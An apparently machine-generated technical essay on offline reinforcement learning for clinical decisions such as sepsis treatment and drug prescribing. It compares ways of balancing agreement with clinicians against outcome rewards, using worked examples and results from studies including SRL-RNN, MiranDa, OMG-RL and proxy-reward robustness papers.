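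Unlike potential-based shaping, a bonus for matching the clinician's action doesn't cancel out over a stay, so it can change which policy scores highest. Suppose survival earns +15, death earns −15, each stay has 18 steps and each match earns 1. Policy A matches at every step and saves half the patients, while policy B never matches and saves 90%. Without discounting, A scores 18 + 0 = 18 and B scores 0 + 12 = 12. The bonus per match must be below about 0.67 for B to score higher.

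The total bonus also increases with the length of the stay. Replacing it with a penalty for each mismatch reverses the problem, because an early death stops the penalties.

Scoring agreement once, at the end, avoids both effects. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) does this for a system that investigates a case and then recommends a treatment. The recommendation scores highest if it matches the oncologist's choice exactly, but clinically equivalent alternatives can also earn substantial credit, since more than one choice may be defensible. A separate score measures whether the system's reasoning connects the patient's evidence to the recommendation. The reward also penalises recommending too early and investigating too much.

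A designer can also compare treatments with guidelines instead of with clinicians' decisions. The sepsis reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives +15 for survival and −15 for death, and subtracts 10 for guideline violations. Using guidelines avoids copying one hospital's habits, but it covers only what the guidelines specify. Training multiplies the total by 0.1 and limits it to between −2 and +2, which weakens the penalty for violations when the patient dies. Leaving aside the smaller step-by-step rewards, a violation lowers the reward by 1 when the patient survives (from 1.5 to 0.5) but by only 0.5 when the patient dies (from −1.5 to −2, because the limit rules out −2.5).

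### A loss on the policy

The second form leaves the reward alone and adds a prediction error to the objective that trains the policy:

J(π) = (1 − w) · average Q(s, π(s)) − w · average [ −log π(a_c | s) ]

Here a_c is the treatment the clinician gave, and π(a_c | s) is the probability the policy assigns to it. The error is zero when this probability is one, and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The error applies to each recorded decision separately, whereas a bonus in the reward adds up over all later steps.

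In an invented example, clinicians are equally likely to give treatments A and B. After A, 90% of them agree on the next treatment, but after B the most popular next treatment has only 30% support. The bonus at each step is 0.1 times the share of clinicians who would make the same choice as the policy, and the policy makes the most popular choice at the second step.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
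|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Bonus now | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Bonus at the next step | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Total | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The bonus leads to choosing A, even though B is equally common and has the better outcome, because clinicians disagree about what to do after B. A supervised loss depends only on how common the current choice is, which is the same for A and B, so B is chosen for its better outcome.

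Accumulating the penalty in the value estimate also helps, because it reduces overestimates for rare treatments before Q-learning carries them back to earlier decisions. A loss on the policy helps only indirectly, by making the policy less likely to choose rare treatments later.

In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) compared the two placements of the penalty on four simulated robot-control tasks, where they could measure each policy's actual performance. Putting the penalty inside the value estimate usually worked slightly better with the best settings, but was also slightly more sensitive to the settings. That sensitivity is a bigger drawback in medicine, where designers can't try each setting on patients.

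### A penalty on divergence

The third form compares the whole policy with the clinician policy, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_c) = Σ π(a | s) · log [ π(a | s) / π_c(a | s) ]

The sum runs over all treatments. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In each state, training maximises

Σ π(a | s) · Q(s, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_c)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution:

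π*(a | s) = π_c(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the solution and rearrange it to get Q(s, a) = β · log [ π*(a | s) / π_c(a | s) ] + β · log Z(s).
2. Substitute this for Q in the objective. The π_c terms cancel, which leaves β · log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).
3. The first part does not depend on π. The second part is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

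In the state from the AI Clinician replication, clinicians chose the rare treatment 6 times and the common one 161 times, and the rare one's invented value was 0.15 higher. The ratio of the rare treatment's probability to the common one's is therefore (6/161) · exp(0.15/β).

| Penalty strength β | Probability of the rare treatment, relative to the common one |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67 times |
| 0.05 | 0.75 times |
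| 0.1 | 0.17 times |
| 1 | 0.04 times |
| Clinicians' own practice | 0.04 times |

As β grows, the policy approaches clinicians' practice, and as it shrinks, the policy concentrates on the highest-value treatment that clinicians use. If clinicians have exactly zero probability of choosing a treatment, so does the policy, however high the treatment's value. But a neural network trained to estimate the clinician policy rarely outputs an exact zero, so a large enough error in the estimated values can still make the policy favor a treatment that nobody has given.

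This penalty is closely related to the matching bonus. *Know Your Boundaries* (2022) proves that penalising KL divergence is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from the value and rewarding the policy for spreading its choices. For the clinician policy, the penalty on each treatment is −log π_c(a | s), multiplied by β. The logarithm penalises rare treatments much more heavily than an agreement score equal to the share of clinicians who choose the treatment. If that share falls from 25% to 1%, the score drops by 0.24, but −log π_c(a | s) rises from 1.4 to 4.6.

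A small divergence does not make a policy safe. Suppose clinicians give a dangerous dose to 0.1% of patients in some state and the policy gives it to 1%. If everyone else gets the same treatment as before, the divergence is only 0.014. *BRAC+* (2021) proves the related result that two policies can differ in value by any amount even when the divergence between them is small.

The penalty also works best when the recorded decisions were good. *Iteratively Refined Behavior Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls reliance on expert or near-optimal data the penalty's main limitation.

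A related but stricter method sets a threshold for how likely clinicians were to choose an action. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* estimates how often clinicians gave loop diuretics in each state, then stops the policy from choosing actions that fall below the threshold. Above it, how common an action is has no further effect. Pei and colleagues instead apply the restriction when the system gives advice, by choosing among candidate actions that resemble clinicians' choices.

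*Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the KL penalty to diffusion models, which are more flexible policies that turn random noise into an action over many small steps. The method adds up the divergence at each step, and the paper proves that the best policy is the same as under the ordinary penalty. If clinicians commonly use two different doses of a drug, such a model could represent both without averaging them.

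### What counts as a small disagreement

The choice of similarity measure determines which departures from practice are cheap.

| Measure | What counts as a small disagreement | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Nothing, since every mismatch costs the same | How far apart two treatments are |
| Dose distance | A dose slightly higher or lower | Doses at which a small change is dangerous |
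| Jaccard overlap | One drug added to or missing from a long list | Which drug it is |
| Probability | A treatment that many clinicians choose | Whether a rare treatment is nearly the same as a common one |

Exact match on the AI Clinician's grid counts 179 mL and 181 mL of fluid as different treatments, but 600 mL and 3,000 mL as the same. Coarser categories raise the agreement rate without changing the advice. *medR* sorts dialysis doses into low, middle and high before comparing them, though it measures agreement after training instead of rewarding it.

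Dose distance works well in the 179 mL case but less well when clinicians are divided. If half of them give no fluid and half give 1,000 mL, the dose with the smallest average squared distance is 500 mL, which none of them gave.

Jaccard overlap, the number of drugs on both lists divided by the number on either, can penalize a harmless difference more than a dangerous one. Suppose a doctor prescribes ten drugs. Adding an eleventh that the patient is allergic to gives an overlap of 10/11, or 0.91. Replacing one of the ten with an equally good alternative gives 9/11, or 0.82. The dangerous change lowers the overlap half as much as the harmless one. Comparing drug categories instead of exact drugs removes the penalty for the harmless swap, but it also removes the penalty for swapping in a drug from the same category that is unsafe for the patient.

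Agreement can be measured using either the policy's probabilities or the clinicians'. The supervised loss uses the probability the policy gives to the treatments clinicians chose, so it penalises a policy for ruling out any treatment in the records. The KL penalty above uses the probability that clinicians would choose the policy's treatments, so the policy can settle on one of several accepted treatments. If clinicians are evenly split between A and B and the policy always chooses A, the supervised loss is infinite, while the KL divergence is 0.69.

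Wu and colleagues tried four ways of measuring the distance between policies and found that none was consistently better. They suspect this was because, in their data, the actions recorded in any one state varied little, and they expect the choice to matter more in other settings. Medicine may be one such setting, since clinicians often treat similar patients differently.

### SRL-RNN

Wang and colleagues called their 2018 system SRL-RNN (supervised reinforcement learning with a recurrent neural network). They used 22,865 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing. Every 24 hours, the system chooses any combination of drugs from a list of 1,000. A second version chooses from 180 drug categories instead. The reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

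SRL-RNN uses the second form, the supervised loss. Because doctors prescribe many drugs at once, the loss checks each drug separately:

L = −(1/K) · Σ [ yₖ · log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) · log(1 − pₖ) ]

K is the number of drugs, pₖ is the policy's probability of prescribing drug k, and yₖ is 1 if the doctor prescribed it and 0 otherwise. L replaces the prediction error in the objective given above for the supervised loss.

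Training uses three connected networks. One summarises the patient's history up to that day, and another, the *actor*, turns the summary into a probability for each drug. The third, the *critic*, estimates the value of the resulting prescription. For each drug, the critic indicates whether a higher probability would raise that value, and the doctor's prescription indicates whether it would improve the match. The actor's update is the weighted sum of these two signals. After training, the system no longer needs the critic.

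The researchers compared SRL-RNN with methods that used one signal or combined the two differently:

| Method | Overlap, drug categories | Estimated mortality, drug categories | Overlap, exact drugs | Estimated mortality, exact drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only (D3Q) | 0.109 | 20.3% | 0.064 | 21.2% |
| D3Q with prescriptions added to the value function | 0.206 | 19.8% | 0.143 | 20.1% |
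| Imitation only | 0.512 | 21.7% | 0.376 | 22.1% |
| Imitation plus values learned beforehand | 0.524 | 20.9% | 0.378 | 21.3% |
| Separately trained imitation model, blended with an outcome model | 0.517 | 19.6% | 0.363 | 20.2% |
| SRL-RNN | 0.563 | 15.3% | 0.409 | 15.7% |

The overlap figures are fairly reliable because they are based on comparing recommendations with real prescriptions. Adding prescriptions to the value function helped much less than training the policy on them directly, though differences between the networks may explain part of the gap.

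Wang and colleagues also varied the mixing weight within SRL-RNN. Weights of 0.5 and 0.6 gave both the highest overlap with doctors' prescriptions and the lowest estimated mortality. Surprisingly, a mixture matched doctors better than imitation alone, which is trained only to match them. The outcome signal may have kept the network from memorising quirks of the training prescriptions. A weight of 0.5 does not give the two terms equal influence, because the ±15 reward sets the scale of the value estimate, while the imitation loss is an average over hundreds of drugs.

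### Why the mortality estimates are weak evidence

Nobody treated patients with SRL-RNN, so its 15.3% mortality is a calculation. The method comes from Raghu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues applied it as follows:

1. Estimate a value for each day of each test admission, and sort the values into narrow bins.
2. Label every value from an admission 1 if the patient died and 0 if the patient survived.
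3. Average the labels in each bin to get a curve that links value to mortality.
4. Find the average value that the new policy expects, and read the mortality off the curve.

The curve shows that patients with low values died more often under their doctors' treatment. Much of this is due to severity of illness, since very sick patients have low values whatever the treatment. The last step assumes that raising a patient's value by changing the treatment lowers mortality as much as an equal rise from being less sick.

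The new policy's expected value is also likely to be too high, because training favours treatments whose value is overestimated. Gottesman and colleagues found an extreme case in their sepsis data, where mortality was 21%. With rewards of ±100, the doctors' policy had a value of about 30, and a value of 50 would imply that no patients died. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which is impossible. A mortality curve would convert such a value into a very low death rate, hiding the error.

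Raghu and colleagues checked their curve against their own test patients, and it gave a mortality of 13.9% for the doctors' policy, close to the actual 13.7%. But this tests the curve only on the treatment patients received. The robot simulations allowed a more direct check, in which Wu and colleagues found that value estimates were a poor guide to true performance even when they looked reasonable.

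SRL-RNN's results also show how unstable the measure is. For one comparison method (imitation plus values learned beforehand), estimated mortality was 18.4% when the system used only vital signs, laboratory tests and similar measurements. It rose to 20.3% with diagnoses added, and to 21.3% with demographic details as well. This difference of 2.9 percentage points is more than three times the gap between the outcome-only and imitation-only methods.

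As a second piece of evidence, Wang and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest, at 1.6%, among patients whose prescriptions differed least from SRL-RNN's advice. But they measured the difference by counting drugs, and patients on few drugs are probably healthier and have prescriptions with less room to differ. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in sepsis doses, even when they compared the doses with a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone.

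Wang and colleagues acknowledge that estimated mortality is not the same as mortality in a real clinic, but describe the estimate as the standard measure for computational tests. *Advancing Multi-Organ Disease Care* (2024) still uses it, estimating mortality from a curve fitted to the clinician policy, following earlier work.

### Prescriptions first, outcomes second

The fourth form has two training stages. The first minimises the prediction error alone, and the second starts from the resulting policy and adjusts it to increase the value. If the second stage has no agreement term, it has the same best policy as training only on outcomes. Only the starting point and the limited amount of further training then keep the policy near clinicians' practice, so the number and size of the updates set the balance between agreement and outcomes, as a mixing weight would. Riachi and colleagues describe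 a sepsis system that relied on small updates to stay close to clinicians' practice.

*MiranDa* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) models this sequence on a doctor's education, in which clinical experience follows textbook learning. The system first learns to predict the drugs that doctors prescribed, then learns to shorten the estimated hospital stay. To estimate the stay, it finds patients of similar age who had the same procedures and averages the stays of up to 50 whose drug lists are closest to the recommended one.

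MiranDa switches between the two stages repeatedly. It starts making outcome-based updates when the estimated stay for a group of patients is at least 0.2 days shorter than their actual stay, and continues until the advantage disappears. Because the estimate comes from a lookup, training cannot calculate how changing one drug would affect the stay. The prescription error mostly determines the updates, and the outcome only slightly changes their direction.

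The gains were tiny. Over 30 random splits of MIMIC-III, the average estimated stay fell from 11.137 days with imitation alone to 11.126 days, a difference of about 16 minutes. Overlap with doctors' drug lists rose from 46.97% to 47.24%. Doctors' actual prescriptions had an estimated stay of 11.088 days, so neither version did as well as the doctors by the system's own measure.

An estimate that gave every patient the overall average would match actual stays as closely as the researchers' estimate does (11.088 days estimated, 11.087 actual), so the match they cite is little evidence that their estimate is reliable. The study included only patients who left hospital alive. This stops early deaths from counting as short stays, but it also means that the results would not show whether a drug combination killed patients.

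### Inferring the reward from clinicians' behaviour

The fifth form, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward that would explain clinicians' decisions. The designer doesn't have to choose an outcome proxy, and a policy trained on this reward can optimize for the inferred goal more consistently than clinicians do. But unless the designer adds outcome data, the reward reflects only what clinicians appeared to want.

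Lim and Lee (2024), in *OMG-RL*, applied this to heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. Their method assumes that clinicians are more likely to produce a course of treatment τ if it has a higher total reward R(τ):

P(τ) ∝ p(τ) · exp(R(τ))

Here p(τ) accounts for how patients' conditions change. A neural network represents the reward, and training goes through these steps:

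1. Use the records to train a model that predicts how a patient will change over the next hour after each dose.
2. Let the current policy treat simulated patients in this model.
3. Adjust the reward so that clinicians' recorded courses score higher than the simulated ones.
4. Adjust the policy to score higher under the new reward, and return to step 2.

Lim and Lee checked the result against a standard blood test, aPTT, which measures how long blood takes to clot. As training progressed, the policy also scored better on a separate reward for keeping aPTT between 60 and 100 seconds. This suggests that the inferred reward reflects a real clinical goal, although the patients were simulated.

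More data did not always increase the total reward, which was 11.7 with 100 patients' records, peaked at 19.5 with 500 and fell to 12.7 with 1,500. Lim and Lee suggest this happened because the quality of treatment varied between patients. If the totals were calculated with the inferred reward, they may not be comparable, since each run learned its own reward.

Lim and Lee left aPTT out of the patient's state, although clinicians use it to set the dose. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why such omissions matter. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, and the records omit blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice 25% of the time, even though every choice was right.

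Many different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. For example, if the reward is always zero, any set of decisions is optimal. Classical methods choose among these rewards by assuming that clinicians act almost optimally. Tan and colleagues note that this is often untrue because expertise, hospital protocols and patients vary.

Newer methods relax this assumption by separating better decisions from worse ones. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first uses a rule to label sepsis decisions as poor. In one version, a decision is poor if organ failure worsens, lactate rises to at least 4, and blood pressure ends up outside a set range. The method then trains one policy on the poor decisions, another mainly on the rest, and a third that mixes the two. It learns a reward that ranks these three policies in the expected order, and uses that reward to train a final policy.

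This makes the labels depend on patient outcomes again, which reintroduces confounding, since a patient may get worse despite the best available treatment. A second version of the rule compares each decision with the average result for similar patients, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. The main result is a drop in estimated mortality from 14.76% with the best earlier method to 11.87%, but this estimate again relies on grouping patients by expected reward.

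*Extracting Clinician's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2022) makes the inferred reward easier to inspect by using models that show how each measurement contributes to it. Its results matched several clinical guidelines, whereas the simpler linear model from earlier studies often contradicted them. A reviewer could use such a model to check whether an inferred reward favours something no clinician would endorse.

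*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides of a system's advice as a new source of agreement data. Unlike an ordinary prescription record, an override shows which of two treatments the clinician preferred for that patient. Overrides are meant to become rarer as the system learns clinicians' reasons for them, but they would also become rarer if clinicians stopped checking the advice.

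## Setting the weight between outcome and agreement

Every form of the agreement term has a number that sets its strength, such as b for a matching bonus, w for a supervised loss or β for a divergence penalty. The designer needs to know the scale of the outcome term to judge whether that number is large or small.

### What one match costs

If the final reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and a share p of patients survive, the average final reward is 2p − 1. A five-percentage-point rise in survival, say from 80% to 85%, therefore adds 0.10. With a bonus of 0.1 for each step that matches the clinician, one match per stay adds as much as that rise, and matching at all 18 steps of a stay adds as much as a 90-point rise.

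Sepsis studies differ widely in their final rewards. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, give 100 for survival and nothing for death. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, use 24 and −24. The same bonus of 0.1 would mean something different in each system:

| Final reward | Example | Value of a five-point rise in survival | Survival given up for one match |
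|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | The case above | 0.10 | 5 points |
| ±15 | SRL-RNN | 1.5 | 0.33 points |
| ±24 | Wu, Li and colleagues | 2.4 | 0.21 points |
| 100 or 0 | Sun and Tang | 5 | 0.10 points |
| ±100 | AI Clinician | 10 | 0.05 points |

The last column divides the bonus by the gap between the reward for survival and the reward for death, ignoring discounting. This is the simplest way to put the two terms in comparable units. An intensive-care doctor can say whether one match should count as much as a third of a percentage point of survival, but probably has no opinion on whether b should be 0.1.

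This conversion works only when survival is the whole outcome term. For other rewards, Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, divide the value estimate by its average size in the data:

α · Q(s, π(s)) / average |Q| − (π(s) − a)²

The second part is the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. A larger α means less imitation, the reverse of w. With this scaling, a single setting of α = 2.5 worked across a range of simulated robot tasks. Results were about the same at 2 and 3. On some tasks they began to fall at 1, where imitation has more weight, and at 4, where value has more weight.

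Dividing by the average value is a flawed way to scale survival rewards, because the average depends on where the designer puts zero. Suppose two treatments have survival rates of 82% and 78%. With rewards of 100 for survival and 0 for death, their values are 82 and 78, and the scaled difference is 0.05. With rewards of 100 and −100, the values are 64 and 56, and the scaled difference is 0.13. Both reward schemes represent the same preference, but the second gives the outcome more than twice as much influence. Dividing by the typical gap between treatments for the same patient would avoid this problem.

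### Three drugs

Even when outcome and agreement are in comparable units, a single weight may not achieve everything the designer wants. In an invented example, a patient could receive one of three drugs. Drug A is the usual treatment, drug B is better but less common, and drug C is contraindicated but looks much better in the records than it is.

| Drug | Estimated benefit | True benefit | Share of clinicians who choose it |
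|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The system picks the drug with the highest score, where the score is (1 − w) × benefit + w × share. This gives a straight line for each drug:

- A: 0.60 + 0.20w
- B: 0.70 − 0.52w
- C: 0.90 − 0.88w

| w | A | B | C | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | C |
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.81 | C |
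| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.72 | C |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.46 | A |

The lines for A and C cross where 1.08w = 0.30, at w = 0.278. Below that weight the system recommends C, the dangerous drug, and above it the system recommends A, the usual one. It never recommends B, because C scores higher than B below w = 0.556 and A scores higher than B above w = 0.139.

Now suppose a hard rule removes C, leaving A and B. B has the higher reward at any weight below 0.139, and choosing it gives the patient a true benefit of 0.70. No weight could achieve that benefit without the rule.

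B can win without the rule only if the records overrate C slightly. If C's estimated benefit is 0.72, B beats C above w = 0.111 and loses to A above w = 0.139, so B wins only between those two weights. This range disappears once C's estimate reaches about 0.726. A designer who doesn't know the true benefits could not find such a narrow range.

With a logarithmic agreement term, the score becomes benefit + β × ln(share). The treatment with the highest score is the one that the divergence penalty makes most likely. The logarithms of the three shares are −0.22, −1.71 and −3.91.

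| | Linear share | Logarithm of share |
|---|---|---|
| C wins | w below 0.278 | β below 0.081 |
| A wins | w above 0.278 | β above 0.081 |
| B wins once a rule removes C | w below 0.139 | β below 0.067 |
| B wins with no rule, if C's estimate is 0.72 | w from 0.111 to 0.139 | β from 0.009 to 0.067 |
| Highest estimate for C at which B can still win | 0.726 | 0.847 |

The logarithm penalizes rare treatments more, so it allows a larger error in C's estimate. But at the original estimate of 0.90, B still never ranks first.

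The weight on agreement must be high to block a dangerous treatment that the records overrate, but low to allow a good treatment that few clinicians use. A rule can block treatments with documented contraindications. The weight then only has to guard against the remaining errors in the value estimates, so the designer can set it lower.

### Calculating a weight from the quality of the proxy

The worse the outcome proxy, the more weight agreement should get. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a formula. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome under current practice, and σ the standard deviation of the proxy. They subtract from the expected proxy reward

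σ · √(1 − r²) · √D

where D is the chi-squared divergence. It measures how differently the new policy and current practice distribute patients over states and treatments. If the new policy's gain in proxy reward is larger than this penalty, they prove that its true outcome is also better than under current practice. The proof requires that the new policy never leads to a combination of state and treatment that current practice never produces.

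Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train instead for the worst true outcome that is consistent with r. With the proxy scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their penalty has a strength of √(1 − r²) / r, and D is slightly smaller. The two formulas nearly agree for a good proxy and differ greatly for a poor one:

| Correlation r | √(1 − r²) | √(1 − r²) / r |
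|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.18 |

Nobody knows r, and Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose it. They suggest estimating it from cases in which both the proxy and the true reward are available. A hospital could do this by asking specialists to grade a sample of past decisions. If 100 graded decisions gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from 0.46 to 0.71, and the second formula would give a strength between 0.99 and 1.94. Decisions for the same patient resemble one another, so the real interval would be wider.

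Both teams tested their methods on a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy put too much emphasis on the cost of insulin. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained these health scores, in thousands, each with the best weight they found:

| Training | Health score |
|---|---|
| Existing dosing policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy only | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on disagreement at each step (KL) | −73.4 |
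| Proxy with a penalty on divergence over states and treatments (chi-squared) | −47.6 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

The step-by-step penalty prevented the disaster, but no weight produced a policy clearly better than the one training started from. A policy can give slightly less insulin than usual at every step, and so agree closely with usual practice each time, while the patient's glucose drifts far out of range. If none of the weights tried improves on existing practice, the problem may be the form of the agreement term.

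Liu, Sun and Zheng trained their method on the same simulator with different assumed values of r. The existing policy scored −79.7 in their runs.

| Assumed r | Health score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −125.1 | −126.4 |
| 0.6 | −95.9 | −84.7 |
| 0.7 | −51.7 | −18.8 |
| 0.8 | −33.3 | −11.3 |
| 0.9 | −48.2 | −1.7 |

They chose 0.9 because it had the best worst-case score, although 0.8 was better for the simulated patients. They calculated each worst-case score with the r assumed in training, and a higher r generally makes the worst case milder, so high settings tend to score better. The low settings penalise divergence most heavily, yet they did worse than the policy they were supposed to stay near. One possible reason is that a neural network estimates the divergence, and the paper notes that the network may miss rare events in this simulator.

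### Sweeping the weight

In practice, designers try several weights and compare the results. *SRL-RNN*'s developers did this when they settled on weights of 0.5 to 0.6. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that most healthcare studies had instead fixed such settings before training, for lack of guidelines, and proposes choosing them with off-policy evaluation on validation data. A sweep could go like this:

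1. Put both terms in comparable units and apply the hard rules. Divide the records by patient into training, validation and test sets.
2. Train at eight or so weights, including pure outcome and pure imitation, with several random starting points for each. For β, space the values by factors of two or three, because its useful range may span several orders of magnitude.
3. On the validation set, plot three things against the weight: the estimated outcome with its effective sample size, the agreement with clinicians, and the rule violations. Count a violation whenever the policy's first choice is a treatment that a rule then removes.
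4. List the patients whose advice changes between neighbouring weights. Have clinicians review a sample without knowing which weight produced which advice.
5. Choose the weight by a criterion written down in advance, then run the test set once.

The combined score is not useful for choosing the weight, because it measures something different at each value of w. In the three-drug example without a rule, the highest score among the drugs is 0.90 at w = 0, falls to 0.66 at w = 0.278 and rises to 0.80 at w = 1. Choosing the weight with the highest combined score would therefore lead to w = 0 and the contraindicated drug. The count of violations in step 3 would reveal the problem if a rule covers drug C.

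Sun and Tang provide an example of a sweep in sepsis, but instead of a weight, they varied a cut-off on how likely clinicians were to choose a treatment. They tried eight cut-offs with five random starts each, split the patients 70/15/15 and recorded the effective sample size with each value estimate. Repeated runs matter because an offline policy's performance can depend heavily on exactly when training stops, as Fujimoto and Gu found in their robot tasks.

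Clinicians don't fully agree with one another, so full agreement with them is not the target. In *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023), two sepsis policies matched the recorded treatment about 62% of the time, while the estimated clinician policy matched it only 57% of the time. A policy that always makes the most popular choice will usually agree with clinicians more often than they agree with one another. For example, if 80% of clinicians choose drug A and the rest choose B or C, a policy that always chooses A agrees with 80% of clinicians, while two clinicians picked at random may agree only 67% of the time.

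One measure of agreement can also hide what another reveals. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* compares an algorithm with and without a penalty for unusual decisions:

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with clinicians, all steps | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Agreement in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| KL divergence from clinicians | 0.0057 | 0.0052 |
| Deviation in vasopressor dose | 0.496 | 0.572 |

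The penalised policy is closer to clinicians on two of these measures and further away on the other two.

The cases in step 4 are the most informative part of a sweep because they are the patients whose advice depends on the weight. If the advice changes from a common treatment to one that six of 632 doctors have used, a reviewer can look at those six records. If a small change in the weight changes the advice for many patients, the value estimates behind that advice probably barely differ.

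Step 5 guards against choosing a weight because its estimate was lucky. Suppose eight weights are equally good and each survival estimate has an independent standard error of 2 points. On average, the highest of the eight estimates will be 2.8 points too high. The estimates in a real sweep share the same patients, which reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it. A fresh test set removes the bias only if nobody changes the weight afterwards.

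### A divergence penalty of 0.0005

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha (2026) varied the weight, β, of a penalty for diverging from the clinician policy, using data from 18,830 adults in MIMIC-III. The reward combined changes in SOFA and lactate with a final reward of ±15. They multiplied the KL divergence from the clinician policy by β and added the result to the loss for fitting the value estimates.

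The researchers trained five versions with different penalty strengths. At the strongest penalty, 0.005, the error stayed high and the value estimates hardly grew. At 0.00025, the value estimates rose higher but fluctuated late in training. They chose 0.0005 because the error fell smoothly and the value estimates levelled off.

Smooth training curves show that the policy has converged, but it may have converged on a wrong value and give bad advice. The value β = 0.0005 is also specific to this design. The fitting error is a squared difference in reward, so scaling all rewards down to make the final reward ±1 instead of ±15 would make the error 225 times smaller. The same β would then carry 225 times more weight relative to it.

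Purwanti and colleagues then used three estimators to compare the chosen policy with clinicians on the test set. *Weighted importance sampling* averages the results of past patients, giving more weight to those whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations. *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains a model to predict the policy's total reward. The *weighted doubly robust* estimator combines the two.

| Estimator | Clinicians | New policy | Difference |
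|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 | 0.30 |

All three favour the new policy. If the whole difference came from survival, it would be 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Purwanti and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures.

The clinicians' column suggests how far the estimators can be trusted. For the clinicians' own policy, importance sampling should return the average reward in the records. Its estimate of 8.60 is plausible, since 73.6% of patients survived and the final reward alone therefore averages 7.1 before discounting. The other two estimates are about twice the importance sampling estimate. Unless those estimators measure a different total, their error is more than ten times the improvement they are supposed to detect.

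How far the chosen policy departs from clinicians is harder to judge, because the study gives only a written description and a chart of treatment frequencies, with no agreement rate or divergence value. Clinicians mostly used low doses. The chosen policy concentrated on moderate doses, while policies with weaker penalties spread their choices over more of the grid. The middle fluid level in this study is 1.1 to 3.0 litres in four hours, which is much wider and higher than the 50 to 180 mL in the AI Clinician's grid. A reviewer would want to see which patients the policy moved from low to moderate doses.

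### Weights that vary between patients

A single weight applies equally to a decision with thousands of precedents and one with five, and it does not account for differences in what patients want. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, writes the objective as the patient's utility minus λ times the distance from other clinicians, and finds λ difficult to choose. He observes that clinicians routinely set it implicitly. When a patient wants to avoid side effects above all else, a doctor may advise against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe, which amounts to setting λ to zero for that patient.

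The weight can vary with the amount of similar data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* measures how far each recorded decision (the patient's state and the treatment) lies from its ten nearest neighbours. The closest 30% receive no penalty. For the rest, the penalty is the standardised distance U times a weight that grows with U from 0.5 to 2 times a base value. The penalty is 1.25 times the base at U = 1 and 4.9 times the base at U = 3.

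Because the distance includes the patient's measurements, the penalty applies to an unusual patient even when they receive the usual treatment. This lowers the value of every treatment for that patient, which doesn't help to choose between them.

*Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation* (2020) describes a system that departs from clinicians' decisions only where a hypothesis test supports the change. In the paper's sepsis data, the system hardly ever departed from them, and policies that did so more freely had sharply lower estimated values.

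Such a test protects against chance but not against confounding, as the three drugs show if the benefits are recovery rates. Among 100 patients, 80 got A and 18 got B. B's advantage is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.12, so the system keeps A. Among 10,000 patients, the standard error is 0.012, and the system correctly switches to B. But if C is also an option, its apparent advantage over A is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.022, so C passes the test too, even though confounding makes its estimate wrong.

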